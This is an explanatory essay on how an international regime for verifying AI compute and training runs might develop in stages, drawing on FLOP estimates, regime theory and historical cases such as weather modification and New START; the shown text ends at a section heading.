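# How an international regime for verifying AI compute and training runs could form in stages

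## What would be verified, and what an international regime is

Verifying AI compute means checking how much computing power a state or company devotes to advanced AI, and what it does with that power. It exists mostly as a proposal. It attracts interest because, as in arms control, a state that limits its own work may fall behind rivals that do not. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore expect that rival powers may accept limits only if each can check the other.

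Arrangements for such checks could develop in three stages. States would first monitor each other by their own means and consult with one another, then share technical services such as a chip registry, and only later accept binding rules with inspection rights. This sequence organizes the evidence from past cases and is not an established law of how states behave.

### Chips, training runs and FLOP

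The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines "frontier AI" as general-purpose models that can match or exceed the most advanced models of the day at many tasks. Such a model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. In training, computers adjust the weights step by step while processing text, images or other data. A training run is the computation that produces a model or substantially improves one. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question.

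Training and inference both run on AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The H100, made by the American firm Nvidia, is often used as the unit of comparison. Companies house these chips in data centres, which supply electricity, cooling and the fast connections that let thousands of chips work on one task. A group of chips working together this way is called a cluster. "Compute" is common shorthand for the chips and the computing work they do.

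Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations such as multiplying two numbers. This is the total amount of work done, whereas FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume that they reach 40 per cent of their top speed; engineers call this share utilisation. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Its size is then:

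100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

Real training runs have reached this size. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development through public data, estimates that training Grok 4, a model from the American company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question that opened in September 2025, cited this estimate as the largest to that date. A year later, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run.

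Epoch AI also estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and $490 million. On 100,000 chips, those hours amount to about 102 days, so the hardware and time are almost the same as in the worked example. The estimate in FLOP is about 40 per cent higher, however, because the published figures imply about 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, while the example assumes 4 × 10^14. Someone who knew the number of chips and the number of days, but not how fast the chips ran, could easily misjudge a run's total FLOP by that much.

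Outsiders usually know less. The Grok 4 figures rest largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI warns are often vague. When a developer discloses too little to calculate training compute directly, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's scores on standard tests, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, from around mid-2025, has 33 entries, and it could not confidently rule out another 22. A private institute can accept that margin of error, but a government that has agreed to limit its own training runs probably could not.

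### Why compute, and how well it stands in for capability

States ultimately care about capability, meaning what a model can do. Capability is hard to inspect. So are data and algorithms, two of its inputs, because people can easily copy and move them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board sees several reasons to start from compute instead. Frontier models need a great deal of it. The hardware is physical and bulky, so others can find it, count it and measure its performance, and a supplier can withhold it. Few firms are involved in making it, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

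Training Grok 4 is estimated to have used 310 gigawatt-hours over about 102 days, an average draw of about 125 megawatts. A state would struggle to hide a run that uses this much power in an office building.

Large runs are also few. Epoch AI identified Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 FLOP. Extending current trends, it projected about 30 notable models above that line by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A rule that applied only above 10^26 FLOP would therefore exempt nearly all AI work at first, though the number of runs to check would climb quickly. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, partly because checking anything smaller would mean intruding on small clusters and even consumer hardware. They concede that a frontier model may not need large-scale deployment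 to be dangerous.

Lawmakers have already used training compute in this way. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10^26. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that neither threshold accounts for inference.

That omission matters because training compute is only loosely linked to capability, and the link is weakening. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires, by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 a year according to studies cited in *The Closing Window* (2026). Developers can also distil a large model, which means training a smaller one to reproduce much of its performance. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that what a company deploys then no longer reflects the original training run. Developers can also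 spend more compute when the model is used, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. In Ansari's example, a capability that takes 10^26 training FLOP when the model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 when it makes heavy use of inference. A threshold at 10^25 would cover only the first of these models.

One response would be to monitor inference as well, but the tools for that are not ready for use between rival states. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for overseeing inference and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. He concludes that training thresholds work as a first screen for potentially powerful models but cannot be the basis for a whole system of governance. The *Summary* of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival,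 likewise calls training compute a "useful, though imperfect" proxy.

How much the imperfection matters depends on what states want from verification. A limit on training compute meant to cap what AI systems can do will miss some capable systems, and more of them each year. Training compute is a more useful proxy for states that want notice that a rival is about to train something unusually large, because a frontier run still requires chips, power and coordination that leave traces before the model is finished.

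### Three different claims to check

Monitoring means collecting information, such as satellite photographs of a data centre, power meter readings or logs of what a chip did. Verification means judging from that and other evidence whether a party's claim is true or its commitment has been kept. Enforcement is what other parties do once they conclude that the claim is false or the commitment has been broken. Baker and colleagues point to the separation of these roles in nuclear non-proliferation, where the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. A chip designed to block forbidden computations would combine verification and enforcement. Refusing to admit inspectors does not by itself show whether a forbidden run took place, but an agreement can treat the refusal as a breach of procedure.

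A state might want to check three claims about another state's compute, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

One claim to verify is a state's declaration of how many AI chips it has and where they are. The declaration is false if the state keeps a hidden cluster. MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, since many data centres never train AI and the chip supply chain is narrow. Even with a complete inventory, verifiers would know little about how the chips are used. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a large stock of chips is not in itself a sign of frontier training.

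A verifier can check whether a run exceeded an agreed threshold by accounting for how the chips were used. At the speeds in the worked example, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip working for one day. The cluster of 100,000 chips supplies ten million chip-days in 100 days. If its operator can show what the chips did for eight million of them, the remaining two million are too few for a secret run of that size, but if the operator can account for only six million, the remaining four million are more than enough. This check works only if the chip inventory is accurate. Unaccounted chip-days at several sites can also add up to enough for a secret run, because a developer can spread one run over many data centres.

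The third claim is that a declared run matched its owner's description. A company may correctly report its chips and total compute but still misstate which data it used or what model the run produced. Checking this involves the code, data and weights, which companies and governments guard most closely. The technical methods for checking without exposing them need the operator's cooperation.

A state that wanted to cheat would look for the claim that the other side checks least well. Baker and colleagues note that the chance of catching a cheat who chooses the easiest route equals the chance of detection on that route, however good the other checks are. For example, perfect records from every declared data centre would be of little use against a state with an undeclared one.

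### What makes an arrangement a regime

Checks of this kind could rest on a single deal between two governments or on a more durable arrangement, which political scientists call a regime. Most of them start from *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982), which defines a regime as a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which states' expectations converge in one area of international relations.

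Each of Krasner's four terms has a plausible counterpart in AI. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right, such as the belief that a surprise leap in a rival's AI could set off a dangerous reaction. Norms are general rights and obligations, such as a duty of states to notify each other of very large training runs. Rules are specific instructions, such as a requirement to declare every run above 10^26 FLOP thirty days ahead. Decision-making procedures are the ways the parties make collective choices, including how they would change that threshold.

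Krasner treats new rules or procedures as changes within a regime, so long as the principles and norms stay the same. Two states that lowered their threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would still have the same regime. The regime would end if they gave up the idea that they owe each other notice, even if the forms and offices remained. AI changes so fast that the numbers will need frequent revision, and states can revise them without ending the regime.

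A treaty is a written agreement that legally binds states. It may be part of a regime, but a regime can also rest on unwritten understandings, and a treaty may settle a single matter without creating wider expectations. An organisation is a body with staff, a budget and offices. Middlebury's *International Regime*, a teaching text, gives the gold standard as an example of a regime without codified rules or a bureaucracy. In the nuclear field, the regime comprises a treaty (the Non-Proliferation Treaty), an organisation (the International Atomic Energy Agency) and the shared expectation that most states will not build nuclear weapons.

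Krasner's article reports that Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, objected to the concept because she thought regimes merely reflect power and interest and collapse when either shifts. Her objection is strongest in security. Regimes help states that would all do better by coordinating, but not states that each want only to widen their lead over the other. Krasner cites the political scientist Robert Jervis on how few regimes exist in security affairs, which are closer to this kind of rivalry than most economic questions are. The case below depends on whether AI is too.

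### The reference case

In *Proving the Negative* (August 2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes a hypothetical agreement that is specific enough to test ideas on and that he calls deliberately demanding. The United States and China would agree that anyone planning a training run above a set number of FLOP on covered chips (the types named in the agreement) must declare it in advance. The agreement would forbid undeclared or unmonitored runs above the threshold, but it would not limit the size of declared runs.

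Each country's laws would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive a narrow set of these records and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence pointed to a breach, the secretariat could request managed access, which is a visit under conditions that protect unrelated secrets. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

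Each side would gain warning of the other's large training runs. These runs have to be declared in advance because they can be short. Epoch AI puts the computing power of the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, at roughly 700,000 H100 chips. At the same utilisation, a site of that size could finish the worked example's 100-day run in about two weeks. A government that learned of the run only afterwards would be too late to prepare.

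Daley assumes that both governments value this warning, but says he has not shown it. He considers the assumption plausible if both expect development to continue, if neither believes a small lead would turn into a lasting monopoly, and if the burden of emergency efforts to catch up after a surprise would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. The assumption fails if the leading state thinks its lead could become decisive, because warning would then help only the state behind and the leader would have no reason to take part. Better instruments cannot fix this, because the two states would lack a common interest.

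The restriction to two countries is a simplification too. Other states host relevant chips and cloud services, and a working arrangement would need their cooperation.

No such agreement exists, and Daley presents the one he describes as a thought experiment. The United States and China announced an AI dialogue in September 2026, but it commits them only to talk and does not require them to declare training runs.

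## The idea that regimes form in stages

The question of whether talks such as the US-China dialogue on AI tend to lead to shared technical work, and then to binding rules, predates AI. Scholars have proposed several ways to divide the formation of a regime into stages, but they mean quite different things by "stage."

### What counts as a stage

Oran Young, an American political scientist who has written mostly about environmental agreements, divides regime formation into agenda formation, negotiation and operationalisation. During agenda formation, an issue gains governments' attention and they come to see it as a particular kind of problem. Negotiation runs from the first serious bargaining to the signing of an agreement. Operationalisation puts the agreement into practice, as parliaments pass laws, offices hire staff and the work receives funding.

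Young's phases describe how a single agreement develops. A hotline between two capitals and a ban with inspectors both go through all of them. Under Young's scheme, the US-China dialogue would fall somewhere in agenda formation, but the scheme gives no reason to expect a hotline before a ban.

In 1975 the journal *International Organization* devoted a special issue to how states respond to new technology, including studies of nuclear power, communication satellites, fishing and weather modification. Its opening essay, John Gerard Ruggie's *International responses to technology*, ranks regimes by how far they integrate their members' conduct. The loosest, a common framework, pools national activities without putting them in any order. A joint facility goes further by making those activities compatible, for example through shared safety standards. A common policy schedules and directs national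 activities and, at the most integrated end, replaces independent national action, as when the European body Eurocontrol manages upper airspace for several countries.

Ruggie reports from the case studies that changes in regimes are "rarely if ever unidirectional" and more often go in several directions at once, and he does not treat this ranking as a series of stages. He also classifies regimes by function. The nuclear safeguards regime, which is well advanced in the first ranking, falls into the lowest functional category, informational, even though it has inspectors, because it detects and reports diverted material but does nothing further.

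Two more articles from the special issue are relevant. According to its abstract, Ernst Haas's *Is there a hole in the whole?* (1975) matches types of interdependence between states to forms of cooperation, and treats the evolution of organisations as a process of learning. *International responses to weather modification* (1975), by the international lawyer Edith Brown Weiss, projects advances in weather modification, and the problems they might cause, over several time horizons, according to its abstract. It then compares the responses needed with those that states are likely to make. Neither abstract sets out a sequence from self-help monitoring through services to rules.

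Eugene Skolnikoff, another American political scientist, sorted the work of international bodies by function. His categories, as Ruggie lists them, include services, operations, the creation and allocation of norms, and the observance of rules together with the settlement of disputes. One body can do several of these at once, and Ruggie complains that nuclear safeguards fit two of the categories. *Technological Developments, Organizational Capabilities, and Values* (Jacobson, 1971) reports that Skolnikoff found existing institutions unable to meet the demands of foreseeable technology and concluded that new institutions might meet them better than an enlarged United Nations. Neither conclusion addresses which function should come first.

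Diplomats can build a regime in stages by following a framework convention with protocols. States first sign a general treaty that commits them to cooperate, share research and keep meeting, then add specific limits. The Vienna Convention of 1985 was such a treaty for protecting the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 added timetables for cutting the chemicals that destroy it. Levy, Young and Zuern (1994), in *The Study of International Regimes*, offer a reason why this method can work. A regime with weak rules but a strong procedure for revising them can help its members learn and then agree on new rules. They call such regimes evolutionary and find many examples in environmental protection.

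Framework conventions are a precedent for moving from consultation to binding limits, but they start with a treaty that is already legally binding, and they do not always lead to stricter rules. The 1992 climate convention led to the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which bound developed countries to emission targets. The 2015 Paris Agreement then let each country set its own targets.

In a 2000 article on hard and soft law, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal compare agreements by how binding they are, how precise they are and how much authority they give a third party. Hard law is high on all three, and soft law is weaker on at least one. Soft law is easier to agree on and leaves room to adjust when the future is uncertain, and some of it hardens over time. But Abbott and Snidal hold that states often choose soft law because it suits them. On their view, a US-China consultation would not necessarily have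 failed if it had not become a treaty after thirty years.

None of these accounts states the sequence from self-help monitoring and consultation to shared services to binding rules, though for Haas and Weiss this is based only on their abstracts. The sequence is a synthesis, and joining its parts requires an argument that none of these writers makes. It can start from Ruggie's description of governments as preferring to act alone or with one partner, and turning to collective arrangements only when nothing else will work. Skolnikoff adds the idea of services as a distinct kind of work, and framework conventions provide a precedent for adding limits later.

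### The argument and its weak points

The argument begins with uncertainty, because governments that know little about each other's work tend to prepare for the worst. Regular exchange helps them tell routine activity from alarming activity. Ruggie describes situations in which one state's actions leave others unsure whether they can carry on with their own affairs. His main example is nuclear proliferation, for which he suggests that collective action can provide early warning. In the reference case, a few years of talks about planned data centres might teach each government what normal growth looks like in the other country, so a new site with 100,000 chips would be less likely to set off an emergency programme.

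Exchanging information can reduce ignorance, but it cannot resolve conflicting interests. According to Ruggie, technical facts do much to shape cooperation when states want to discover or understand something, but political purposes dominate when they want to manage it. For example, the measure that maximises the catch of a fishery may also put fishermen out of work, and more data on fish would not settle which matters more. Better information could even make agreement harder. If talks persuaded the leading state that its lead in AI was secure, it would have less reason to sign an agreement like Daley's. Early exchange is therefore most useful where the danger comes from misunderstanding.

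Once states exchange information regularly, they may find it cheaper to collect some of it together. The data then have a common standard, and the staff who handle them answer to more than one government. The World Weather Watch, which the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) runs, is a good example of how such a service can start. From 1873 into the 1950s, reformers proposed a central international institute for weather data, and governments rejected every proposal. Ruggie suspects they did so partly because an institute would have duplicated the work of national weather services and competed with them for funds. The World Weather Watch instead left the work with those services and had them follow a common plan. For the same reason, a chip registry assembled from national records might succeed where a new world agency would not.

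Trust in weather data may not carry over to data about chips, however, because states rarely lose anything by sharing a temperature reading. Weiss, in *Management of Weather and Climate Disputes* (1983), observed that nearly all states routinely supplied weather data unless they were at war with each other. She also saw signs that states with their own global observation systems might retreat from the shared one. Ruggie similarly noticed in the case studies that scientists' ideas shaped an arrangement while the issue was a low political priority, but that senior levels of government tended to redefine it in more traditional terms once they became involved. An inventory of the most advanced AI chips would involve senior officials from the start. A joint registry could still train capable staff and settle technical standards, but governments might stop supplying it with data in a crisis, when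 they needed it most.

The last part of the argument is that testing the methods of verification makes rules acceptable. A government will hesitate to accept a limit if it cannot tell whether its rival will comply, or how many of its own secrets the checks will expose. Governments can learn both from trials before anyone is bound. Weiss proposed something similar for large-scale experiments on the weather and climate. A scientific panel would at first only advise on proposed experiments, but she thought it would be more useful if an agreement required states to seek its advice and ensured that they followed it. In the reference case, American and Chinese technicians could monitor a harmless training run together and see whether they caught a discrepancy deliberately planted in the records.

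But a check that works also makes a rule less attractive to any state that wants to keep the option of breaking it. Such a state may prefer a rule that nobody can verify, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification mechanism, shows that states will sign one. It can also postpone a rule indefinitely by asking for one more trial. Trials with volunteers do not test the hardest problem, finding hidden clusters, because a laboratory that volunteers has no reason to hide one. Testing can remove a practical obstacle for governments that already want a rule, but it is unlikely to make other governments want one.

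Because each step depends on the one before, moderate doubts about each step create a large doubt about the whole sequence. Suppose exchange reduces uncertainty in 70 per cent of cases, a shared service follows in 70 per cent of those, and binding rules follow in 70 per cent of what remains. Only about a third of the arrangements that began with talks would then reach binding rules (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). The percentages are invented, but they show why one should not expect most consultations to end in a treaty with inspectors, even if each step is likely to follow from the one before.

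### Weather modification as a test

Weather modification offers a fuller test, because scholars tried early on to predict the regime that would govern it, and half a century has passed since. In cloud seeding, the best-known technique, aircraft or ground generators release particles, often of silver iodide, around which water gathers until it is heavy enough to fall as rain or snow. *International responses to weather modification* reports that more than sixty countries had experimented with modifying the weather by 1975. Neighbours had grounds for dispute, since a state that seeded clouds might take rain that would have fallen across the border.

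For weather modification, the binding rule came before most of the other steps. The staged sequence would predict talks and national monitoring first, then joint data and trials, and binding rules last. The World Weather Watch, a service of a kind, dates from the 1960s, but it was for forecasting.

The United States had used weather modification for military purposes in Southeast Asia, and officials briefed a Senate subcommittee on it in a secret 1974 hearing, later declassified. The Senate had already voted 82 to 10 in July 1973 in favor of seeking a treaty against environmental modification as a weapon, according to the notes to *International responses to weather modification*. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Weather Modification as a Weapon of War* (1974) contains a hearing on two resolutions with the same aim. The resulting convention opened for signature in May 1977 and prohibits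 military or other hostile use of environmental modification techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects".

States could agree on this quickly because they gave up little. Nobody had shown that weather modification was a reliable weapon, and the ban still allowed peaceful cloud seeding. It also provided few ways to check compliance. A party that suspects a breach can ask for a committee of experts to look into the facts, or complain to the UN Security Council, but it has no right to send inspectors.

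Advance notice and consultation came up for general agreement later, although the sequence would put them at the beginning. In September 1979, government experts met in Geneva under the auspices of the WMO and the UN Environment Programme and wrote the *Draft Document Concerning Co-operation Between States in Weather Modification* (1979). It recommends that states collect information on their weather modification activities and make it available to the WMO. Before an activity that is likely to affect another country, they should assess the environmental consequences and give timely notice, "to the extent possible". If a country that might be affected asks for consultation, they should agree without unreasonable delay.

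All of these provisions are worded as what states "should" do. The draft has no inspectors and no procedure for deciding who is right when governments disagree about an effect. The state planning the activity is also the first to judge whether it is likely to affect anyone else, and therefore whether the provisions apply. The reference case would avoid part of this difficulty, because both sides can know a FLOP threshold beforehand. Levy and colleagues cite the legal scholar Thomas Franck, who argues that clear rules exert a stronger pull towards compliance.

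A joint trial of cloud seeding, the kind of shared test that is supposed to prepare the way for rules, went no better and did not reach the testing stage. In 1976 the WMO launched an international project to find out how much seeding increases precipitation, and concentrated on choosing a site in Spain. Six years later the project's board recommended against starting the experiment there for the time being and asked for more preliminary studies.

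The arrangements have changed little since. The UN Environment Programme's governing council adopted recommendations on notice and consultation in 1980. The 1977 convention remains in force. Canada and the United States have a 1975 agreement to exchange information about their weather modification activities, and the WMO still provides scientific guidance. No general treaty requires states to declare peaceful weather modification in advance or to admit inspectors.

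The most likely reason is that the technology disappointed. Weiss wrote in 1983 that only fog dispersal had become widely accepted as effective. Under most conditions, scientists could not separate the results of seeding from natural variation, so a country could not prove that its neighbour had harmed it or that it was itself innocent. Weiss thought that people's beliefs about an operation usually mattered more than its actual effects. She noted that the United States had cancelled its hurricane modification programme. In 1971 a scientific study group had recommended that states agree to prevent very large experiments until scientists reached a consensus on the consequences, but they had still not reached one by 1983. According to the abstract of Weiss's 1975 article, cooperation would depend on whether states had sufficient incentives, and it seems they did not.

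Weather modification is therefore evidence that regimes do not advance through stages automatically, but it is only weak evidence that staged growth would fail for AI. Cloud seeding improved too slowly to worry governments. AI has not disappointed in that way, so governments have more reason to want rules, but it may change faster than they can negotiate. In fisheries, Ruggie reports, technology advanced just fast enough to prevent states from establishing regimes that they had already judged necessary.

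### Skipped stages and reversals

Like the 1977 ban, the limits on missiles and missile defences that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in 1972 were binding but had no shared services behind them. Each country checked the other's compliance with its own satellites and other national means, without a joint data centre or inspectors. This was enough because silos and submarines are large and hard to hide. Whether states could do without shared services for AI depends on how much they can learn about training runs from outside, and counting data centres is easier than finding out what the chips inside them compute.

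Other regimes have lost powers that their founders gave them or hoped to give them. Six western European states founded Euratom in 1957 to develop nuclear energy together. Its supporters wanted a common policy to replace national ones and an organisation to plan, decide and carry out the work. Ruggie describes most of its later history as the dismantling of that design, which was complete by about 1968. The founders had exaggerated how much they needed each other, they wanted different things from the project, and France had far greater nuclear capabilities than its partners. The European Community's next programme for science and technology covered a wider range of policy, but its function was basically to inform. A single line of stages cannot represent cooperation that expanded to more subjects while losing authority.

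The clearest recent reversal is the end of New START, the nuclear arms treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010. It was a mature regime by the standard of the three-stage sequence. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, allowed each up to 18 on-site inspections a year, and required both to exchange data and notifications about their forces. It also barred each side from interfering with the satellites and other national means the other used to monitor it.

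New START's verification measures broke down before its numerical limits expired. The United States and Russia stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, although it said it would respect the limits, and the United States withheld data in response. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the parties had used in 2021, so it expired in February 2026.

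For its last three years, New START came close to what Levy and colleagues call a dead letter regime, in which the rules exist on paper but the parties' expectations no longer converge. The delay before its legal end fits a broader pattern in which regimes change later than power does. *The demand for international regimes* (Keohane, 1982) objects to the theory that regimes rise and fall with the dominance of one state, because the theory cannot explain this lag. In the reference case, too, declarations and visits could stop long before either government renounced the agreement, so a party that relied on the agreement's legal status would notice the decline late.

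The expiry of New START also weakened the self-help monitoring that supposedly comes before a binding rule, so the two countries did not simply return to an earlier stage. Each can still photograph the other's missile fields, but it no longer receives declarations to compare with the pictures, and the treaty's promise not to interfere with satellites has gone. Levy and colleagues mention an argument that regimes survive a decline in relations better when they are embedded in a network of others. New START had little support of that kind. The United States had left the treaty on missile defences in 2002, eight years before New START was signed, and it left the one on intermediate-range missiles in 2019.

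### Which cases enter the record

Histories of successful regimes can make staged growth look more common than it is. In 1994 Levy and colleagues noted that much of the research examined single cases or compared a few. They reserve the term "classic regime" for cases with explicit rules that states generally follow, and say that these form the core of the field. Researchers who draw their cases from that core leave out the issues that governments discussed for years without reaching any agreement.

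Suppose that governments open talks on forty technologies and that eight of these later come under binding rules with inspection. A historian who studies only those eight will find that talks came first every time. A government that wants to know where new talks will lead needs the share of all forty that reached binding rules, which is 20 per cent. To judge whether the talks helped, it also needs the rate for technologies that had no preliminary talks. If two out of ten of those came under such rules, that rate is also 20 per cent, and the talks may have made no difference.

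The 1975 studies are less open to this criticism than most, because they include Euratom's decline and the fisheries that regimes never caught up with. Ruggie expected a count of all regimes for science and technology to show mostly looser forms of cooperation and very few of the most integrated kind. If he was right, it would be normal for a regime to stay at consultation or shared services. But the studies cover non-military technologies, and an agreement on frontier AI between the United States and China would at least partly concern security, where lasting regimes have been rare.

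Levy and colleagues were working towards a database of international regimes, mainly environmental agreements, so that researchers could test such claims on many cases. For AI, a more useful list would include every technology with military value that rival states have opened talks on, even if the talks produced no agreement.

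## How detection and publicity affect compliance

A government that has promised to declare its large training runs may still be tempted to hide one. Its choice depends partly on whether others would find out and what they would do with the information. Detection means finding a breach and identifying who committed it, and publicity means telling other states, an international body or the public about it. Scholars have studied both for decades, mostly in trade, pollution, fisheries and nuclear weapons, and they disagree about how much either achieves without a threat of punishment.

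### Probability, speed and attribution

Detection varies in probability, speed and attribution (how clearly it shows who was responsible). A monitoring system can be good at one of these and poor at the others.

Suppose that in the reference case one side secretly carries out a four-month training run, and the other side has a 20 per cent chance of discovering it in any given month. The chance of missing it in all four months is 0.8^4, or about 41 per cent, so the chance of discovery is 59 per cent. But if each month's evidence arrives at the end of the month, the last batch comes when the model is already finished, so the chance of discovery while the run is still under way is 49 per cent. If analysts need another month to establish who is behind the run, that chance falls to 36 per cent. A very large site might finish the same run in two weeks, which at the same monthly rate would leave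 only about an 11 per cent chance of noticing it before it ends.

Slow detection may still deter a government that expects to be caught eventually. If the traces last and the search continues at the same rate for a year, the chance of discovery rises to 93 per cent. But slow detection does not provide the early warning that Daley's agreement is meant to give.

Attempts to attribute a violation can fail. On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash typical of one over the ocean far south of Africa. Suspicion fell on Israel and South Africa, both of which had joined the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. A scientific panel convened by the White House concluded that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion, but other American government scientists disagreed. The United States accused neither country. Analysts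 might similarly be sure that a data centre in a third country was training a large AI model but not know who had rented the chips.

False alarms also make accusations harder. Suppose analysts watch 100 large data centres, one of which hosts a forbidden run. Each month they have a 20 per cent chance of spotting the forbidden run and a 2 per cent chance of wrongly suspecting each of the other centres. On average, they will raise about two false alarms a month and one correct alarm every five months, so about one suspicion in eleven will be right. A government with that record would be unwise to publish every suspicion.

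The effect of publicity depends on its audience. A government that suspects a breach can raise it privately with the other side, which leaves room for an explanation or a quiet correction. It can also take the matter to an international body whose judgement carries more weight than a rival's. *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties* gives the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose governing board declared Iraq in 1991 and North Korea in 1993 to be in violation of their safeguards agreements. Finally, the government can inform the public. Roginko (1994), in *Domestic Compliance with International Environmental Agreements*, cites research suggesting that rich countries with weak environmental policies, such as Britain on acid rain, may respond to political embarrassment or to pressure from their own scientists and citizens. Such pressure is much weaker where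 the government controls the press.

### Compliance without a central authority

States keep many of their agreements even though no world police force punishes them for breaking a treaty. Oran Young, whose phases of regime formation appeared above, set out to explain this in *Compliance & Public Authority* (1979), which covers systems with and without a central authority. He treats compliance as a choice in which violation is always an option. According to *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons, 1998), Young counts an actor as compliant when its behaviour conforms to prescribed behaviour, and as in violation when the two differ significantly.

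In Young's theory, an actor may comply because it fears punishment, because the rule suits its interests, because others reward compliance or press for it, out of a sense of obligation, or from habit. Roginko quotes his description of obligation as a sense of duty that does not rest on explicit calculations of costs and benefits. Punishment and social pressure require someone to notice the breach, while a government that complies from duty or habit would do so unobserved. Better monitoring therefore mainly affects governments that are already tempted to cheat.

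Young applied the theory to two agreements. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows them underground as long as no radioactive debris crosses the testing country's border. It created no organisation or inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own instruments, which could detect the flash of an explosion or its debris in the air.

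Borderline cases still arose. In January 1965, a Soviet underground explosion released debris that the United States detected near Japan. The US government asked for an explanation, the Soviet government answered that the amount was too small to matter, and the two let the issue drop. The ban on open-air testing survived, perhaps because neither side mistook a leak for a return to such tests. A FLOP threshold would produce similar cases, for instance when a developer stops a run just below the limit and later resumes training the same model.

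The other application is the North Pacific fisheries convention, which the United States, Canada and Japan signed in 1952. Japan agreed not to fish certain stocks, including salmon in the eastern part of the ocean. The convention set up a commission to study the stocks but left enforcement to the member states. Officials of any member could board and detain a suspected vessel, but only the vessel's own country could try the crew.

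Like a nuclear test, an undeclared training run is large and rare. In other ways it is closer to illegal fishing, because private companies do most of the work and a foreign government can act against them only through their home state. Roginko observes that environmental treaties, too, often regulate companies and individuals that governments only partly control. In the reference case, an American laboratory might exceed the threshold without telling the US government. China would then need to know whether the US government had broken its promise or had failed to notice a breach by one of its companies, and would probably suspect a broken promise.

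### Who notices a breach and who reports it

Treaties differ greatly in who monitors compliance. Inspectors check nuclear facilities, while most human rights bodies mainly collect reports that governments write about themselves. Xinyuan Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, explains this variation by looking at the victims of a breach. She assumes that governments follow their interests and have limited resources, so they pay for monitoring only if they want the information and cannot get it more cheaply.

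Her first step is to identify the victims and ask whether their own government has reason to protect them. If the victims are other states, as in most security agreements, they look after themselves. When a government abuses its own citizens, its interests are opposed to theirs. When a breach harms private parties abroad, their government's incentive varies. Governments tend to defend their exporters, but they may want to protect citizens from foreign pollution while sparing their own industries the cost of compliance.

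Dai then considers whether the victims can easily detect the breach, which requires them to notice its effect and identify who caused it. An exporter that meets an illegal import barrier can do both. Fishermen with empty nets see the effect but may not know who took the fish, and victims of ozone depletion do not notice the effect directly. Combining the two conditions gives four monitoring arrangements.

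| | Victims can easily detect the breach | Victims cannot easily detect the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Governments protect the victims | Victims and their governments monitor (world trade rules) | The treaty organisation monitors (International Monetary Fund, nuclear non-proliferation) |
| Governments do not protect the victims | Victims and non-governmental organisations monitor (human rights) | Non-governmental organisations monitor (many environmental agreements) |

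World trade rules need few inspectors because companies do much of the work of detecting violations. A company hurt by a foreign trade barrier complains to its government, which decides whether to bring a formal case. The World Trade Organization also conducts general reviews of national policy, but Dai reports that these have not produced accurate and complete information on compliance.

Victims of human rights abuses know what happened to them but may face more abuse if they speak out, so independent groups collect much of the evidence. When Japan was about to submit its second report to the UN Human Rights Committee in 1987, twelve Japanese organisations obtained advance copies and published their own reports in response.

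Governments often fail to file reports under environmental agreements too. Dai cites an American audit of seven treaties that found only 13 of 57 parties filed any report in 1990. Groups such as Greenpeace supply some of the missing information, but they choose their targets and often care more about political effect than about a complete record.

Dai gives the International Monetary Fund and the nuclear regime as examples of central monitoring. Governments that lend money want to know whether a borrower is keeping its promises but cannot easily observe its finances, so the Fund's staff visit the borrower and report to the Fund's executive directors, usually in private. Other states would be the victims of a secret nuclear weapons programme but may feel no effect unless the violator tests a weapon, so IAEA inspectors visit declared facilities and compare records with materials. Dai says routine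 inspections are six months apart. On that schedule, a four-month AI training run could begin and end between two inspections.

### Where an undeclared training run fits

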